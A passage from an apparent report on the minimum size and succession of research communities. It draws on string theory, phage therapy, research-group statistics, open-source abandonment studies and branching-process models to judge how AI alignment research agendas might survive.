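Their employers mattered a great deal. Princeton told Schwarz in 1972 that he would not get tenure, when physics jobs were very scarce. Caltech then offered him a research post with no teaching duties, which it could renew indefinitely as long as a professor supported him and government money lasted. Schwarz believes that Murray Gell-Mann, one of the most eminent physicists of the time, was behind the offer. Gell-Mann also let him use a private gift to bring in visitors, which made it easier to collaborate with Scherk, Green and Brink. In France, the national research organization CNRS hired Scherk in 1969, the year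 he defended his thesis, according to Schwarz (2009) in *The Scientific Contributions of Joël Scherk*. Schwarz's own position was not very secure, because he depended on one patron and did not become a professor until 1985.

By Schwarz's account, he advised more graduate students in the early 1980s than Caltech's five professors of theoretical particle physics combined. About thirty of his students had earned doctorates by 2000. These numbers show that he could recruit, but he doesn't say how many of the students worked on strings before 1984 or how many stayed in research, so the numbers are weak evidence that his students carried on the work.

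Some string theories seemed to have anomalies, quantum effects that would break a symmetry the theories needed to be consistent. The revival began in August 1984, when a calculation by Green and Schwarz showed that in one version these effects cancel exactly. They sent a draft to Edward Witten in Princeton, and Schwarz heard that a day after it arrived all the theoretical physicists there were working on it. By early 1985 the subject was mainstream. According to Gan's *Super Growth In Superstring Research*, a database of scientific papers ranked it as the fifth most prolific field of 1987.

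The newcomers could start quickly because they already had most of the necessary skills. Many had spent the previous decade on supersymmetry and supergravity, related theories that had grown partly out of early string theory. Green and Schwarz had also drawn on this larger community. Two visitors at the summer centre where they were working suggested the method that made the calculation possible, and they could check the result against formulas that Witten and Luis Alvarez-Gaumé had published.

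Citation data are consistent with this. In *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas*, Nakajima, Sasaki and Aida (2026) studied 24,275 papers on superstrings from 1975 to 2005. They linked any two earlier works cited by the same paper and measured how sharply the resulting network divided into clusters. The divisions weakened around the mid-1980s revival, as they would if separate bodies of knowledge were merging. The method tracks literature, though, so it can't show how many people moved between fields.

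Most of what is known about the lean decade comes from Schwarz, who admits that his recollections emphasize his own contributions. Shapiro, another participant, gives a similar account in *Reminiscence on the Birth of String Theory* (2007), describing the subject as so dead by the mid to late 1970s that many younger string theorists assume it began in the 1980s. Interest has since revived, but experiments have not confirmed string theory, and Schwarz thought that many of those who took it up in 1984 were far too optimistic about how soon it would describe the real world.

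### Phage therapy in Tbilisi and Wrocław

Phages are viruses that infect and kill bacteria. Félix d'Hérelle began treating patients with them in 1919, and doctors in several Western countries followed. Antibiotics displaced phages in those countries in the 1940s, because one antibiotic works against many kinds of bacteria, while a phage usually attacks only a few strains. But the institute that d'Hérelle's colleague George Eliava had founded in Tbilisi in 1923 kept making phages for Soviet medicine, and the Hirszfeld Institute in Wrocław, Poland, began using them in the 1950s.

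*Bacteriophage Therapy* (Sulakvelidze, Alavidze and Morris, 2001) puts the Tbilisi institute's peak staff at about 1,200. That is the largest number in any of these cases, but it includes support staff, and the institute often produced several tons of phage preparations a day. Far fewer of the staff must have been scientists who could have led research. The institute had jobs to offer and customers for its products, so it didn't need to persuade students to risk their careers on an unpopular idea.

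That arrangement survived after Stalin's secret police executed its founder in 1937. It was much more vulnerable to the collapse of the Soviet Union, which took away both the institute's funder and its main customers. The institute shrank but kept going, and foreign interest grew in the late 1990s as more bacteria became resistant to antibiotics.

In 2016 a team in San Diego saved a patient named Tom Patterson from an antibiotic-resistant infection with phages from American university laboratories, a company and the US Navy. American doctors who returned to phages didn't rely only on the people who had kept using the treatment, because Western biologists had continued to study phages for other reasons and had much of the skill the doctors needed.

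The two institutes were less successful at finding out how well the treatment worked. The 2001 review describes a Polish series of 550 patients, treated between 1981 and 1986, that reported a 92 percent success rate but had no control group. In a randomized trial in Tbilisi, published in 2021, Leitner and colleagues found that phages did no better than a placebo against urinary infections. One trial of one use doesn't settle how well phage treatment works. But continuity, as defined earlier, requires people who can judge the work as well as do it, and a protected community with few outside critics can preserve a practice for decades without testing it properly.

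### What Griffith and Mullins found

Belver Griffith and Nicholas Mullins compared tightly knit groups from several sciences in *Coherent Social Groups in Scientific Change* (1972). Each group had an acknowledged intellectual leader, an organizer who could be the same person, a geographical centre and a fairly brief period of intense activity. One of the groups Mullins had studied was the "phage group", whose members used phages to found molecular biology and had no connection with phage therapy.

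String theory's lean decade partly matches this description. Schwarz provided intellectual leadership at Caltech, and Gell-Mann did some of the organizer's work by finding money and arranging an invitation to speak at a major conference. Gordan had the intellectual standing but did not build a comparable group of students.

The short lifespan can be a result of success. Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, summarizing this line of research, says that a successful group breaks up because its students succeed and one institution can no longer hold them all. It adds that most groups fail, and that success depends on having a research programme. An agenda pursued by the same people in one building for fifteen years might be stable, or it might never have produced students who could leave and start their own groups.

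The comparison is much less helpful for estimating minimum size. Griffith and Mullins started with groups that had already become coherent, so even an exact average would describe only those groups, and some smaller ones might also have survived.

### Does size explain who survived?

The table includes the first lean period of neural network research, discussed in the previous section. The head counts measure different things, so they allow only rough comparisons.

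| Community | People | Sites | Students | Lean years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 12 named researchers, perhaps a few hundred in all | Scattered across Europe, the US and Japan | Some, number unknown | 1969–1986 | Revived, with thousands of newcomers in about three years |
| Invariant theory | About 20 with biographies, over several generations | Universities in Britain, Germany and the US | Gordan had one | From about 1893 | Shrank but never vanished; other fields absorbed its results |
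| String theory | 2 or 3 committed, about 10 occasional | Caltech, Paris, London | Many at Caltech, number on strings unknown | 1974–1984 | Revived within months |
| Phage therapy | Up to about 1,200, including support staff | Mainly Tbilisi and Wrocław | Trained and employed in-house, number unknown | 1940s to about 2000 | Survived; Western interest returned |

Community size predicts these outcomes poorly. String theory had the fewest committed people but recovered fastest, while phage therapy had by far the most and still spent half a century outside Western medicine. Two or three people were enough for string theory only because hundreds of researchers in neighbouring fields had similar training, so its recovery doesn't show that every agenda can survive with three.

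Whether students could find jobs explains somewhat better which communities survived. Schwarz's students could apply for posts as particle physicists, the Tbilisi institute hired its own people, and neural network researchers could work in psychology or neuroscience. Noether, the only person Gordan had trained, had no paid post. But she changed direction because she found better methods, and a salary might not have kept her on the old ones.

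Having outside users helped a research community survive when those users kept needing its specialists. Hospitals needed a steady supply of phages, so they needed people who could make them. Algebraists could take Hilbert's theorem from his papers and ignore the people still calculating invariants. String theory had no practical use, though its offshoots were useful to other physicists.

Protected employment seems important in the string theory and phage cases, but Gordan had it too. His university chair gave him security for life but didn't require his successor to continue his methods. The Tbilisi institute protected a subject as well as a person, so it could continue after losing its founder. Caltech's arrangement for Schwarz was closer to Gordan's, since there is no sign that Caltech would have hired another string theorist if Schwarz had left in 1978.

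The survivors also all had a large unsolved problem that other people might come to care about, while invariant theory had lost its main one. This explanation fits the four cases at least as well as the one about jobs, and it has little to do with how a community organizes itself.

Four cases can't settle which explanation is right. Suppose a separate coin toss decided whether each of the five factors (size, jobs, outside use, protection and an open problem) was present in each community. A given factor would have a 1 in 16 chance of being present in all three survivors and absent in the one that declined, and the chance that at least one of the five would fit that pattern is 28 percent. The real chance of being misled is higher, because it is debatable whether Gordan was protected or string theory had a use, and anyone who already knows the outcome will be tempted to decide such questions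 in favour of a neat answer.

The sample also leaves out groups that died without leaving much of a record, and more careful reading can't fix that. Even the "dead" case here never quite died, and Fisher could study it only because it had once been a major field with famous members. A group of three that broke up in 1975, without someone like Gell-Mann to find one of them a job, would probably have left a few uncited papers and no oral history. Alignment organizations that recently closed or dropped an agenda are useful evidence partly because the people involved can still describe what was lost.

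## What statistics on research groups say about minimum size

Statistical studies avoid some of the bias in the historical cases because they can cover hundreds or thousands of groups, including many that no historian would write about. The best-known statistical minimum comes from the physicists Ralph Kenna and Bertrand Berche, who estimated a "critical mass" for university research groups in about two dozen disciplines. It ranges from one or two people in pure mathematics to about 25, on one estimate, in computer science.

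Their data don't record any group closing, however. Other researchers have measured what happens after a team or field loses its most important people, which is closer to the question of survival. Some of these figures describe a single team or department and others a community spread over many institutions, so a figure that applies to an agenda pursued at one organization may not apply to one pursued at several.

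### How Kenna and Berche calculate critical mass

Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, treat a group's strength as the sum of two things. Each member contributes something alone, *a* on average. Each pair of members who exchange ideas contributes something more, *b* on average. A group of *N* people contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so its strength is

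*S* = *aN* + *bN*(*N* − 1)/2.

Three people form three pairs, and six people form fifteen, five times as many. Dividing *S* by *N* gives the strength per person, which Kenna and Berche call quality. It rises in a straight line as the group grows.

Quality can't keep rising at that rate as a group grows, because nobody can work closely with fifty colleagues. Kenna and Berche assume that above some size *N*c, the breakpoint, a group splits into subgroups. A newcomer then exchanges ideas mainly with one subgroup, and quality rises more slowly or levels off.

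They tested the model on the UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which expert panels graded the work of university groups. Their quality score gives full weight to the share of a group's work judged world-leading, three-sevenths to the next grade and one-seventh to the grade below that, so a group whose work was all world-leading would score 100. The 45 applied mathematics groups had between 1 and about 80 people. A follow-up paper, *Statistics of statisticians* (Kenna and Berche, 2011), gives fitted values by which a typical applied mathematics group of three would score about 12, a group of six 20, a group of twelve 35 and a group of thirty 44. The breakpoint is at about 12 people.

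Kenna and Berche derived a critical mass from the breakpoint by asking where one extra post would add most to a discipline's total strength. Suppose, as a simplified example, that each member of a group scores as many points as the group has members, up to 12, and that everyone in a larger group also scores 12. A newcomer to a group of 30 adds 12 points to the total. A newcomer to a group of five adds 11, raising its total from 25 to 36, and a newcomer to a group of six adds 13, raising it from 36 to 49. The post therefore adds more to the smaller group once that group has about six members, which is half the breakpoint of 12. Kenna and Berche define the critical mass, *N*k, as half the breakpoint, *N*c, so *N*k = *N*c/2.

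| Discipline | Groups | Critical mass *N*k |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 37 | 2 or fewer |
| Applied mathematics | 45 | 6.2 ± 0.9 |
| Statistics and operational research | 29 | 9 ± 3 |
| Philosophy and theology | 80 | 9.5 ± 1.5 |
| Physics | 42 | 12.7 ± 2.4 |
| Medical sciences | 82 | 20.4 ± 4.0 |
| Computer science | 81 | 5.6, 16.3 or 24.6 |

Several of these estimates are shaky. In pure mathematics, Kenna and Berche found no breakpoint. The smallest group had four people, so they concluded that the breakpoint must be at four or below and the critical mass at two or below. In computer science, three different breakpoints fit about equally well, perhaps because the discipline mixes theorists with people who build things. In statistics, they could not rule out a straight line with no breakpoint, even after leaving out one joint submission from two universities. Agent foundations resembles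 pure mathematics and philosophy, while singular learning theory combines mathematics with computer experiments. The critical mass for such work could be anywhere from 2 to about 25, depending on which disciplines it is compared with.

### Why this is not a survival threshold

Kenna and Berche write that groups below the critical mass are "vulnerable to extinction". But the assessment covered only staff in post on 31 October 2007, so it can't show how many groups had closed or how long the small ones lasted. The critical mass is the size at which funding another researcher in a group becomes a better use of money than funding one in a large group, so a group of four may be a poor choice for that money and still last thirty years.

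Small groups were common in statistics, where eight of the 30 submissions had fewer than nine people. One of them, a group of seven at St Andrews, scored 36.4, almost exactly the discipline's average. The nearest thing to evidence that small groups die out comes from chemistry, where the smallest group had ten people. Kenna and Berche take this to mean that most small chemistry groups had already "petered out", but chemistry departments need laboratories and technicians, so perhaps few ever started small.

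The estimate of critical mass also depends on choices in the calculation. The halving rule is exact only if quality is flat above the breakpoint, and in applied mathematics it keeps rising a little. With the fitted values above, an applied mathematics group needs about ten members, rather than six, before an extra post adds more than it would in a group of 30. A smooth logarithmic curve, which has no breakpoint and therefore no critical mass, explains 73 percent of the variation in applied mathematics scores, compared with 74 percent for the broken line. Kenna and Berche prefer the broken line because it follows from their model of how people interact.

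It is also unclear how far size causes quality, because good groups attract money and recruits and so grow larger. Kenna and Berche accept that this happens but doubt that it is the main mechanism, since successful groups would then keep growing until they reached a perfect score, and the curve bends long before that. But universities hire lecturers partly to teach students, so equally good departments can differ greatly in size, which would also flatten the curve. The score itself may favour large groups. Kenna and Berche (2010) report in *Normalization of peer-evaluation measures of group research quality across academic disciplines* that the mathematics and computing panels gave 20 percent of the weight to the research environment, which included grant income, seminars and research students.

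Researchers who used citations instead of expert grades found no critical mass. A 2010 report by the consultancy Evidence found that larger units tended to have more citation impact, but no minimum size for good performance. Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015), in *Academic research groups*, acknowledge that several citation analyses came to the same conclusion. They reply that people have been looking for a sudden jump in quality, whereas in their model quality rises smoothly as a group passes the critical mass, a transition they call "barely noticeable". They also argue that citation measures are a poor substitute for expert judgment of a group. Neither side has found a size below which good research becomes impossible.

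For a minority agenda, the definition of a group matters more than any of this. A group here is everyone whom one university entered in one discipline, and its members might pursue a dozen agendas. John Schwarz was the only committed string theorist at Caltech in 1978, but by this definition his group included all the university's physicists. If pairs of colleagues help each other in the way the model assumes, a lone researcher can get much of that help from people who work on something else, as long as those people can follow the researcher's work. One or two agent foundations researchers in each of several mathematics departments might therefore do better than the table suggests, while six in an office of their own could get this help only from each other.

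### When scattered authors become a field

Kenna and Berche's numbers apply to one institution. The closest equivalent for whole communities is *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015), a study of how co-author networks change as a field forms. It covers nine fields, from influenza research to nanotechnology. Each author is a point in the network, and a link connects any two people who had written a paper together.

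At first such a network consists of separate clusters, and two groups may work on the same subject for years without writing a paper together. As the field grows, links increase faster than authors, in proportion to *N*^α, where *N* is the number of authors and α is between 1.05 and 1.38 in these fields. In quantum computing α is 1.22, which means that a tenfold increase in authors raises the average number of links per author by about 66 percent. At some point most of the clusters join, and chains of co-authors connect almost everybody in the field.

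Physicists call this kind of change a topological transition, because it alters how the parts of the network connect. After adjusting for size, Bettencourt and Kaiser found that all nine fields went through it in much the same way, although the data near the transition were noisy. Around that time, the networks consisted of tight clusters of collaborators, with only a few people connecting each cluster to the next. Losing one of those people could presumably split the field in two again.

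The number of authors at the transition varied enormously:

| Field | Authors at the transition |
|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza | 18 |
| Scrapie and prions | 61 |
| Cosmic inflation | 114 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 157 |
| Quantum computing | 171 |
| Cosmic strings | 228 |
| String theory | 915 |
| Nanotechnology | 1,460 |
| Sustainability science | 6,285 |

Bettencourt and Kaiser interpret the transition as a sign that researchers have come to share questions, concepts and methods. The size at which it happens isn't a minimum for survival, since string theory got through its lean decade with about a dozen people, far fewer than 915. The counts also appear to be cumulative, so they would include people who wrote one paper and left, and all nine fields grew. In earlier work by the same researchers, the exception was cold fusion, the disputed claim that nuclear fusion can occur at room temperature,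 where the number of links grew no faster than the number of authors.

The transition to one connected cluster of coauthors could be a useful test for an agenda that researchers already pursue at several organizations. If the groups never write papers together, the agenda may be several smaller ones, each of which needs its own successors. The test is not very informative for an agenda at a single organization, because six colleagues who publish together form one connected cluster from the beginning.

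### When a leading scientist dies

Economists use sudden deaths to measure what other researchers lose when an important colleague dies, because the timing of such a death doesn't depend on how well the field is doing. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) identified 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at an average age of 57. It followed their co-authors on the faculties of US medical schools, a sample of 5,267 pairs of star and co-author, and compared them with similar co-authors of stars who had lived.

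After a star scientist died, their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and stayed down. The drop was larger for co-authors who worked on closely related topics. It was not significantly larger for those who had collaborated with the star recently or often, so losing a partner on unfinished projects can't fully explain it. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the star was an irreplaceable source of ideas.

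A loss of 5 to 8 percent is small, but these co-authors were established scientists with their own jobs and laboratories, and each star had 47 of them on average. The study includes no case comparable to a six-person agenda losing its founder.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) extended the method from co-authors to whole subfields. They used 452 deaths, this time including those that followed a long illness. With a program that compares the words and subject headings of papers, they identified 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had been active. The average subfield contained about 76 papers at the time of the death. They compared these subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose stars had survived.

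After the star's death, former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, even excluding papers the star co-wrote. People who had never worked with the star published 8.6 percent more. Total output rose by about 5 percent, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Five years after the death, the outsiders' additional papers fully offset the collaborators' decline.

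By that measure the subfields survived easily, but the stars' own lines of research did less well. The outsiders' papers that cited none of the subfield's earlier work increased by about 14 percent, while their papers that did cite it didn't increase at all, so the newcomers were mostly bringing in ideas from elsewhere. The increase was largest among papers that later became the most highly cited. In the earlier study, the collaborators' total output had fallen by only 5 to 8 percent, so many of them had probably moved to other subjects. A funder who tracked only the number of papers on a topic would not have noticed that the people who knew the old approach were leaving.

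Azoulay and colleagues also found that fewer outsiders entered where the star's collaborators formed a tight network or controlled access to grants and journals. A closed circle of former colleagues may preserve an approach for longer but also keep out people who could improve it.

These subfields could draw on many outsiders. US medical schools alone employed more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, and a biologist can move to a neighbouring topic without retraining from scratch. Far fewer researchers in neighbouring fields have the skills to join an alignment agenda, so the 8.6 percent should not be taken as a forecast for such an agenda.

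### Students whose professors were expelled

Both of those studies concern established researchers. Evidence from Nazi Germany is more relevant to succession. From 1933, the government dismissed professors who were Jewish or whom it considered politically unreliable. Some mathematics departments lost more than half of their professors and others lost none, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their students.

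In *Quality Matters* (2010), the economist Fabian Waldinger studied people who took doctorates in mathematics at German universities in the 1920s and 1930s. He compared how students' results changed in departments that lost eminent professors to Nazi dismissals and in departments that didn't. An increase of one standard deviation in the quality of a department's professors raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of eventually becoming a full professor by 10 points.

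In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger found no sign that losing colleagues led the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts in 1930s Germany to publish less or worse work. This fits poorly with Kenna and Berche's model, which assumes that everyone in a department benefits from everyone else, although German professors then may have worked more independently than researchers do now.

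Together, the two results suggest that losing senior people can damage succession while hardly affecting continuity. The remaining professors carried on, but their students' careers suffered years later. Each result concerns single departments, but German mathematics had many others left, and students could still read the work of mathematicians elsewhere. If an agenda's only two mentors leave, its students cannot get the same training elsewhere.

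### Software projects that lost every key developer

Open-source software is the only area where researchers have counted large numbers of teams that lost all their main contributors. Anyone may read and change an open-source project's code, but a few people usually do most of the work. A project's "truck factor" is the number of people whose departure would put it in serious trouble, named after the idea that a truck might hit them.

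Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, studied 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code. They estimated who knew each file best from who had created and changed it, then found the smallest set of developers who were the main authors of at least half the files. That set was one person in 57 percent of the projects and two people in another 25 percent. They counted a developer as gone after a year without contributing.

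By this definition, 315 projects (16 percent) lost all their key developers at least once. Of these, 128 (41 percent) recovered, meaning that someone new took on enough of the work to count as a key developer. One new person was enough in 86 percent of the recoveries, and 64 percent of the recoveries happened within a year. In about half, the new key developers had already made smaller contributions to the project.

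Popular projects are the most likely to find a rescuer. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects, many of them much smaller. About 90 percent had lost all their key developers at least once, and only 27 percent of those recovered. In 96 percent of the recoveries, a single developer was responsible.

| | Popular projects (2019) | Wider sample (2024) |
|---|---|---|
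| Projects studied | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| Lost all key developers | 16% | 90% |
| Recovered, of those that lost them | 41% | 27% |
| Recoveries due to one new developer | 86% | 96% |

The studies differ on which projects recover. Among the popular projects, those that recovered were younger and had fewer contributors (a median of 32, against 47) when the key developers left. In the wider sample, those that recovered were older and had more contributors. Nourry and colleagues suggest that older projects have had more time to gather users who might step in. Neither study can fully distinguish projects that died from those that were finished, although Avelino and colleagues point out that even finished software needs people to fix its bugs.

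A second key developer seems to have protected projects less than one would expect. About two-thirds of the losses in the 2019 study occurred in projects with one key developer. Roughly 19 percent of those projects had a loss, compared with 13 percent of projects with two or more key developers. If each key developer had a 19 percent chance of leaving, independently of the others, a project with two would have only about a 4 percent chance of losing both. This arithmetic is rough, because the number of key developers on a project changes over time, but it suggests that key people often leave for the same reason.

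One of the larger losses may have come from a common shock. The Point Cloud Library, which processes three-dimensional scans, had six key developers, and all of them had stopped contributing by June 2015. The website and social media accounts of the non-profit that had supported the project had gone quiet in 2014. Avelino and colleagues don't establish that the sponsor's troubles drove the developers away.

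A software project is a single team, so these figures are most relevant to single-organization agendas. They are probably optimistic even for those, because a newcomer can run abandoned code to see whether a change breaks it, and a new maintainer doesn't have to choose a research problem or train anybody. Also, 17 of the 32 rescuers who explained their motives to Avelino and colleagues said they had been using the software themselves. Singular learning theory could attract such rescuers if other researchers came to rely on its measuring tools. Few readers of agent foundations research would have their own work delayed if its authors stopped.

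## Models and experiments on how small communities die out

The open-source records in the previous section come close to giving a death rate for small teams. Nobody has kept such records for research agendas, so any figure for them has to rest on assumed rates. The simple probability model below uses illustrative rates to show how much the risk of dying out depends on the number of mentors, the number of institutions and how long the agenda has to last. Anthropologists have developed a different model, in which the people stay but their skills decay, and other researchers have tested parts of it on groups of volunteers.

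### How a line of mentors dies out

In 1873 Francis Galton asked readers of *The Educational Times* how many surnames would disappear from a colony in which some men had no sons. Henry Watson sent in an answer, and the two published a paper that wrongly concluded that every surname must die out eventually. The French mathematician I. J. Bienaymé had published the right answer in 1845.

The same mathematics applies to mentors. A mentor's successors are the people they train who become mentors in the agenda themselves, and *m* is the average number of successors a mentor has over a whole career in the agenda. A student who finishes a doctorate and moves to another subject isn't a successor, and neither is one who stays for decades without training anybody. A mentor, their successors, those successors' successors and so on form a line, which dies out when nobody in the latest generation has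 a successor.

The number of successors varies from mentor to mentor, partly by luck. The Poisson distribution is a common model for such counts. Under this model, with a mean of *m* = 1.2, a mentor has a 30 percent chance of having no successors, a 36 percent chance of one, 22 percent of two and 12 percent of three or more.

Let *q* be the probability that a line starting from one mentor eventually dies out. If the mentor has *k* successors, the line dies out only if all *k* of their lines do, which has probability *q*^*k*. Averaging over the possible values of *k*, with the Poisson probability of each, gives

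*q* = Σ (e^(−*m*) *m*^*k* / *k*!) × *q*^*k* = e^(−*m*) × e^(*mq*) = e^(*m*(*q* − 1)).

The value *q* = 1 always solves this equation. If *m* is 1 or less, there is no other solution between 0 and 1, so the line is certain to die out. If *m* is above 1, there is also a smaller solution, which is the true probability that the line dies out. For *m* = 1.2, it is 0.69. So even when a mentor on average does better than replacement, the line still dies out about two times in three. The 30 percent chance of failing at the first step accounts for a little under half of that risk.

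If *N* mentors each start a line and the lines do not affect each other, all of them die out with probability *q*^*N*. With *m* = 1.2, that is 0.15 for five mentors and 0.05 for eight. The answer changes a great deal with *m*:

| Average successors per mentor (*m*) | One line dies out | Five lines all die out | Mentors needed to bring the risk to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 100% | 100% | No number is enough |
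| 1.05 | 91% | 61% | 31 |
| 1.1 | 82% | 38% | 16 |
| 1.2 | 69% | 15% | 8 |
| 1.5 | 42% | 1% | 4 |

On these figures, an agenda with four mentors whose students tend to stay is slightly more likely to survive than one with thirty mentors who barely replace themselves. A head count is therefore a very poor guide to long-run survival without information about succession.

The Poisson distribution may understate the risk of dying out, because under it mentors differ only by luck, whereas in practice a few of them may train most of the next generation. The geometric distribution is more uneven and offers one way to allow for this. With the same average of 1.2 successors per mentor, the chance that a mentor has none rises from 30 to 45 percent. A single line then dies out with probability 0.83, all of five lines with probability 0.40, and all of eight with probability 0.23.

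The lines may not be independent either. If an agenda's reputation falls, every mentor in it finds recruiting harder at the same time. Suppose *m* is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.9, permanently and for every mentor. The average is still 1.2, but the risk that five lines all die out rises from 15 percent to about 51 percent, because extinction is certain if *m* is 0.9. Adding mentors can remove only the small risk that remains if *m* is 1.5.

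The model also helps explain why histories of surviving communities are poor guides. With *m* = 1, each founding mentor has an average of one descendant two generations later. But 53 percent of the lines have died out by then, so the surviving lines have an average of 2.1 descendants each. A historian who studied only those lines would conclude that mentors in this field more than replaced themselves, when the average across all lines was one successor per mentor.

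### Why the time horizon matters so much

A funder of alignment research probably cares about the risk over a much shorter time than "eventually". The same equation gives that risk one generation at a time. No line has died out at the beginning, so putting *q* = 0 into the right-hand side gives the chance that a line has died out after one generation. Putting that result back in gives the chance after two generations, and so on.

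With *m* = 1, one line has a 37 percent chance of dying out within one generation and a 53 percent chance within two. The chance that five lines all die out is 4 percent within two generations, 42 percent within ten, and 100 percent in the long run. If an agenda with five lines is needed for only two generations, it therefore has a 96 percent chance of lasting long enough, even though it is certain to disappear eventually.

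If a mentor typically works in an agenda for ten years, two generations are about twenty years. Over five years, most of the present mentors could still be there, and it hardly matters whether they have trained anybody. What matters is whether they leave. The example in the first section had two mentors, each with a 10 percent chance of leaving in any year and no replacements. Successors can be added by letting each mentor produce new ones at a steady rate, 1.2 times as fast as mentors leave. The chance that one mentor's line has died out by year *t* is then

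(1 − 0.9^(*t*/5)) / (1.2 − 0.9^(*t*/5)),

and squaring this gives the chance for both lines.

| Two mentors at the start | Nobody left after 5 years | After 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% leave each year, no successors | 17% | 63% | 92% |
| 10% leave each year, with successors | 11% | 33% | 49% |
| 5% leave each year, no successors | 5% | 29% | 62% |

Over five years, halving the rate of departure protects the agenda far more than training successors does. The 11 percent is also too optimistic, because in the formula a mentor can produce another mentor within weeks, while real training takes years. Over thirty years, training successors protects the agenda more than halving the rate of departure.

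A funder who wants a reserve for the next five years should therefore worry first about what would make the current mentors quit: low pay, insecure posts, or having no one to talk to. But anyone who will be mentoring in year ten probably has to start training in the next few years. Neglecting succession does almost no harm at first, and by the time the harm is visible it may be too late to do much about it.

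### Institutions, and shocks that hit all of them

Mentors also need somewhere to work. Suppose each institution that employs an agenda's researchers has a 10 percent chance per year of closing or dropping the agenda. This rate is twice the one in the first section's example, and both are invented for illustration. A single institution then has a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41 probability of closing or dropping the agenda within five years. If there are three institutions, their failures are independent, and nobody founds a new one, the probability of losing all three in that time is 0.41³ = 0.07.

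Now add a common shock, such as the exit of a funder they all depend on, with a 5 percent chance per year of ending all of them at once. The chance of five years without such a shock is 0.95⁵ = 0.77. For *n* institutions, the chance of losing every one is

1 − 0.77 × (1 − 0.41^*n*).

| Institutions | All gone within 5 years, no common shock | All gone within 5 years, with a 5% yearly common shock |
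|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 54% |
| 2 | 17% | 36% |
| 3 | 7% | 28% |
| 5 | 1% | 24% |
| Any number | Approaches 0% | Never below 23% |

Adding a second institution reduces the risk most, from 54 to 36 percent. With five, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common shock. For an agenda with three institutions, halving the yearly chance of a shock to 2.5 percent lowers the risk from 28 to 18 percent, a larger reduction than it would get from adding two institutions that rely on the same funder. Finding a second funder for one of the three might achieve this for less than it costs to open another office.

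At the same rates, the probability that three independent institutions all close within fifteen years is 0.50. The common shock raises it to 0.77, and adding more institutions cannot bring it below 0.54. These figures should not be taken literally, because people start new organizations and look for new funders over fifteen years. The calculation also treats the loss of an employer as the end of the work there, but researchers who lose their jobs can continue it elsewhere if another employer hires them. The closures described in a later section differ considerably in this respect.

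The *q*^*N* formula is too optimistic for mentors who share an employer. It treats five such mentors as five separate chances of survival, but if nobody else would employ them, they are much closer to a single chance.

### What data could replace the invented rates

To estimate *m*, someone would have to list everyone who has ever led work in an agenda, including those who left, and find out which of their students went on to lead work and train others. Mathematicians keep records of who supervised whom, though a doctorate shows only that someone finished training. In young agendas, many careers are still too short to count.

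Small numbers would still make the estimate imprecise. Suppose twenty mentors had finished their careers in an agenda and had produced 24 successors in total. The observed average would be 1.2, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.7. At 0.7 the agenda is certain to die out, while at 1.7 a line of successors starting from one mentor has a 69 percent chance of lasting forever. Pooling data from several agendas would narrow the range but would require assuming that the agendas are alike.

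Closure rates are easier to measure. If someone followed thirty alignment organizations for five years and the yearly rate was 10 percent, about twelve would close or change direction in that time. They would have to include organizations that closed early and left little trace, and count a team as closed if its employer reassigned it, even if the employer still existed.

The yearly chance of a common shock is the hardest quantity to estimate and, once there are several institutions, the most important. Such shocks are rare and the field is young, so records of past shocks don't narrow the estimate much. Ten years without one would be unsurprising if the yearly chance were 5 percent, and would still happen about one time in twenty if it were 26 percent. Looking at who funds each institution would be more useful. If one foundation supplies 80 percent of an agenda's money at every institution,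 that is enough to show that they could fail together, even without statistics on past shocks.

### Henrich's model of fading skills

The branching model treats all mentors as equally good, but a successor may understand less than the person who trained them, and the successor's best student may understand even less. The agenda then keeps its staff and its publications while the researchers' skills decay. Henrich (2004) modeled this process in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* to explain why a small, isolated population might lose complex technology.

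In Henrich's model, each of *N* people has some level of skill at a task, such as making fishing nets. In every generation, all the learners try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Most of them do worse than that person, typically by an amount α, which is large when the skill is hard to learn. But their results vary, with a spread of β, because they guess, experiment and make lucky mistakes. A few may therefore surpass the expert, and the next generation then tries to copy the best of them. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the side of high skill.

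The larger the group, the further its best member is likely to stand above the average. With a Gumbel distribution, the gap grows with the logarithm of *N*, and the average skill changes in each generation by

Δ*z* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

Copying errors pull skill down, and the chance of finding an exceptional learner pushes it up. Skill holds steady or grows only if *N* is at least

*N** = e^(α/β − 0.577).

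If α is eight times β for a skill, the threshold is about 1,670 people. A population of 4,000 would slowly get better at the skill, but would slowly forget it after shrinking to 1,000. The same decline would do no harm to a simple skill with a ratio of 4, which needs only 31 people. As a complex skill declines, people end up with a simpler version that their numbers can support.

Henrich had whole societies in mind, but his formula also allows a small *N*. A group of six could sustain a skill with a ratio of up to about 2.4, and a group of sixty could sustain one with a ratio of up to 4.7. Tenfold growth raises the limit by only 2.3 because the limit depends on the logarithm of *N*. Reducing the ratio by one has the same effect as making the group 2.7 times as large. If the model is even roughly right, people working on a small agenda should care at least as much about how well they teach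 as about how many of them there are. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a 2024 review of laboratory studies, reports that groups are more likely to accumulate improvements when people can teach or use language than when they have poorer ways of passing on what they know.

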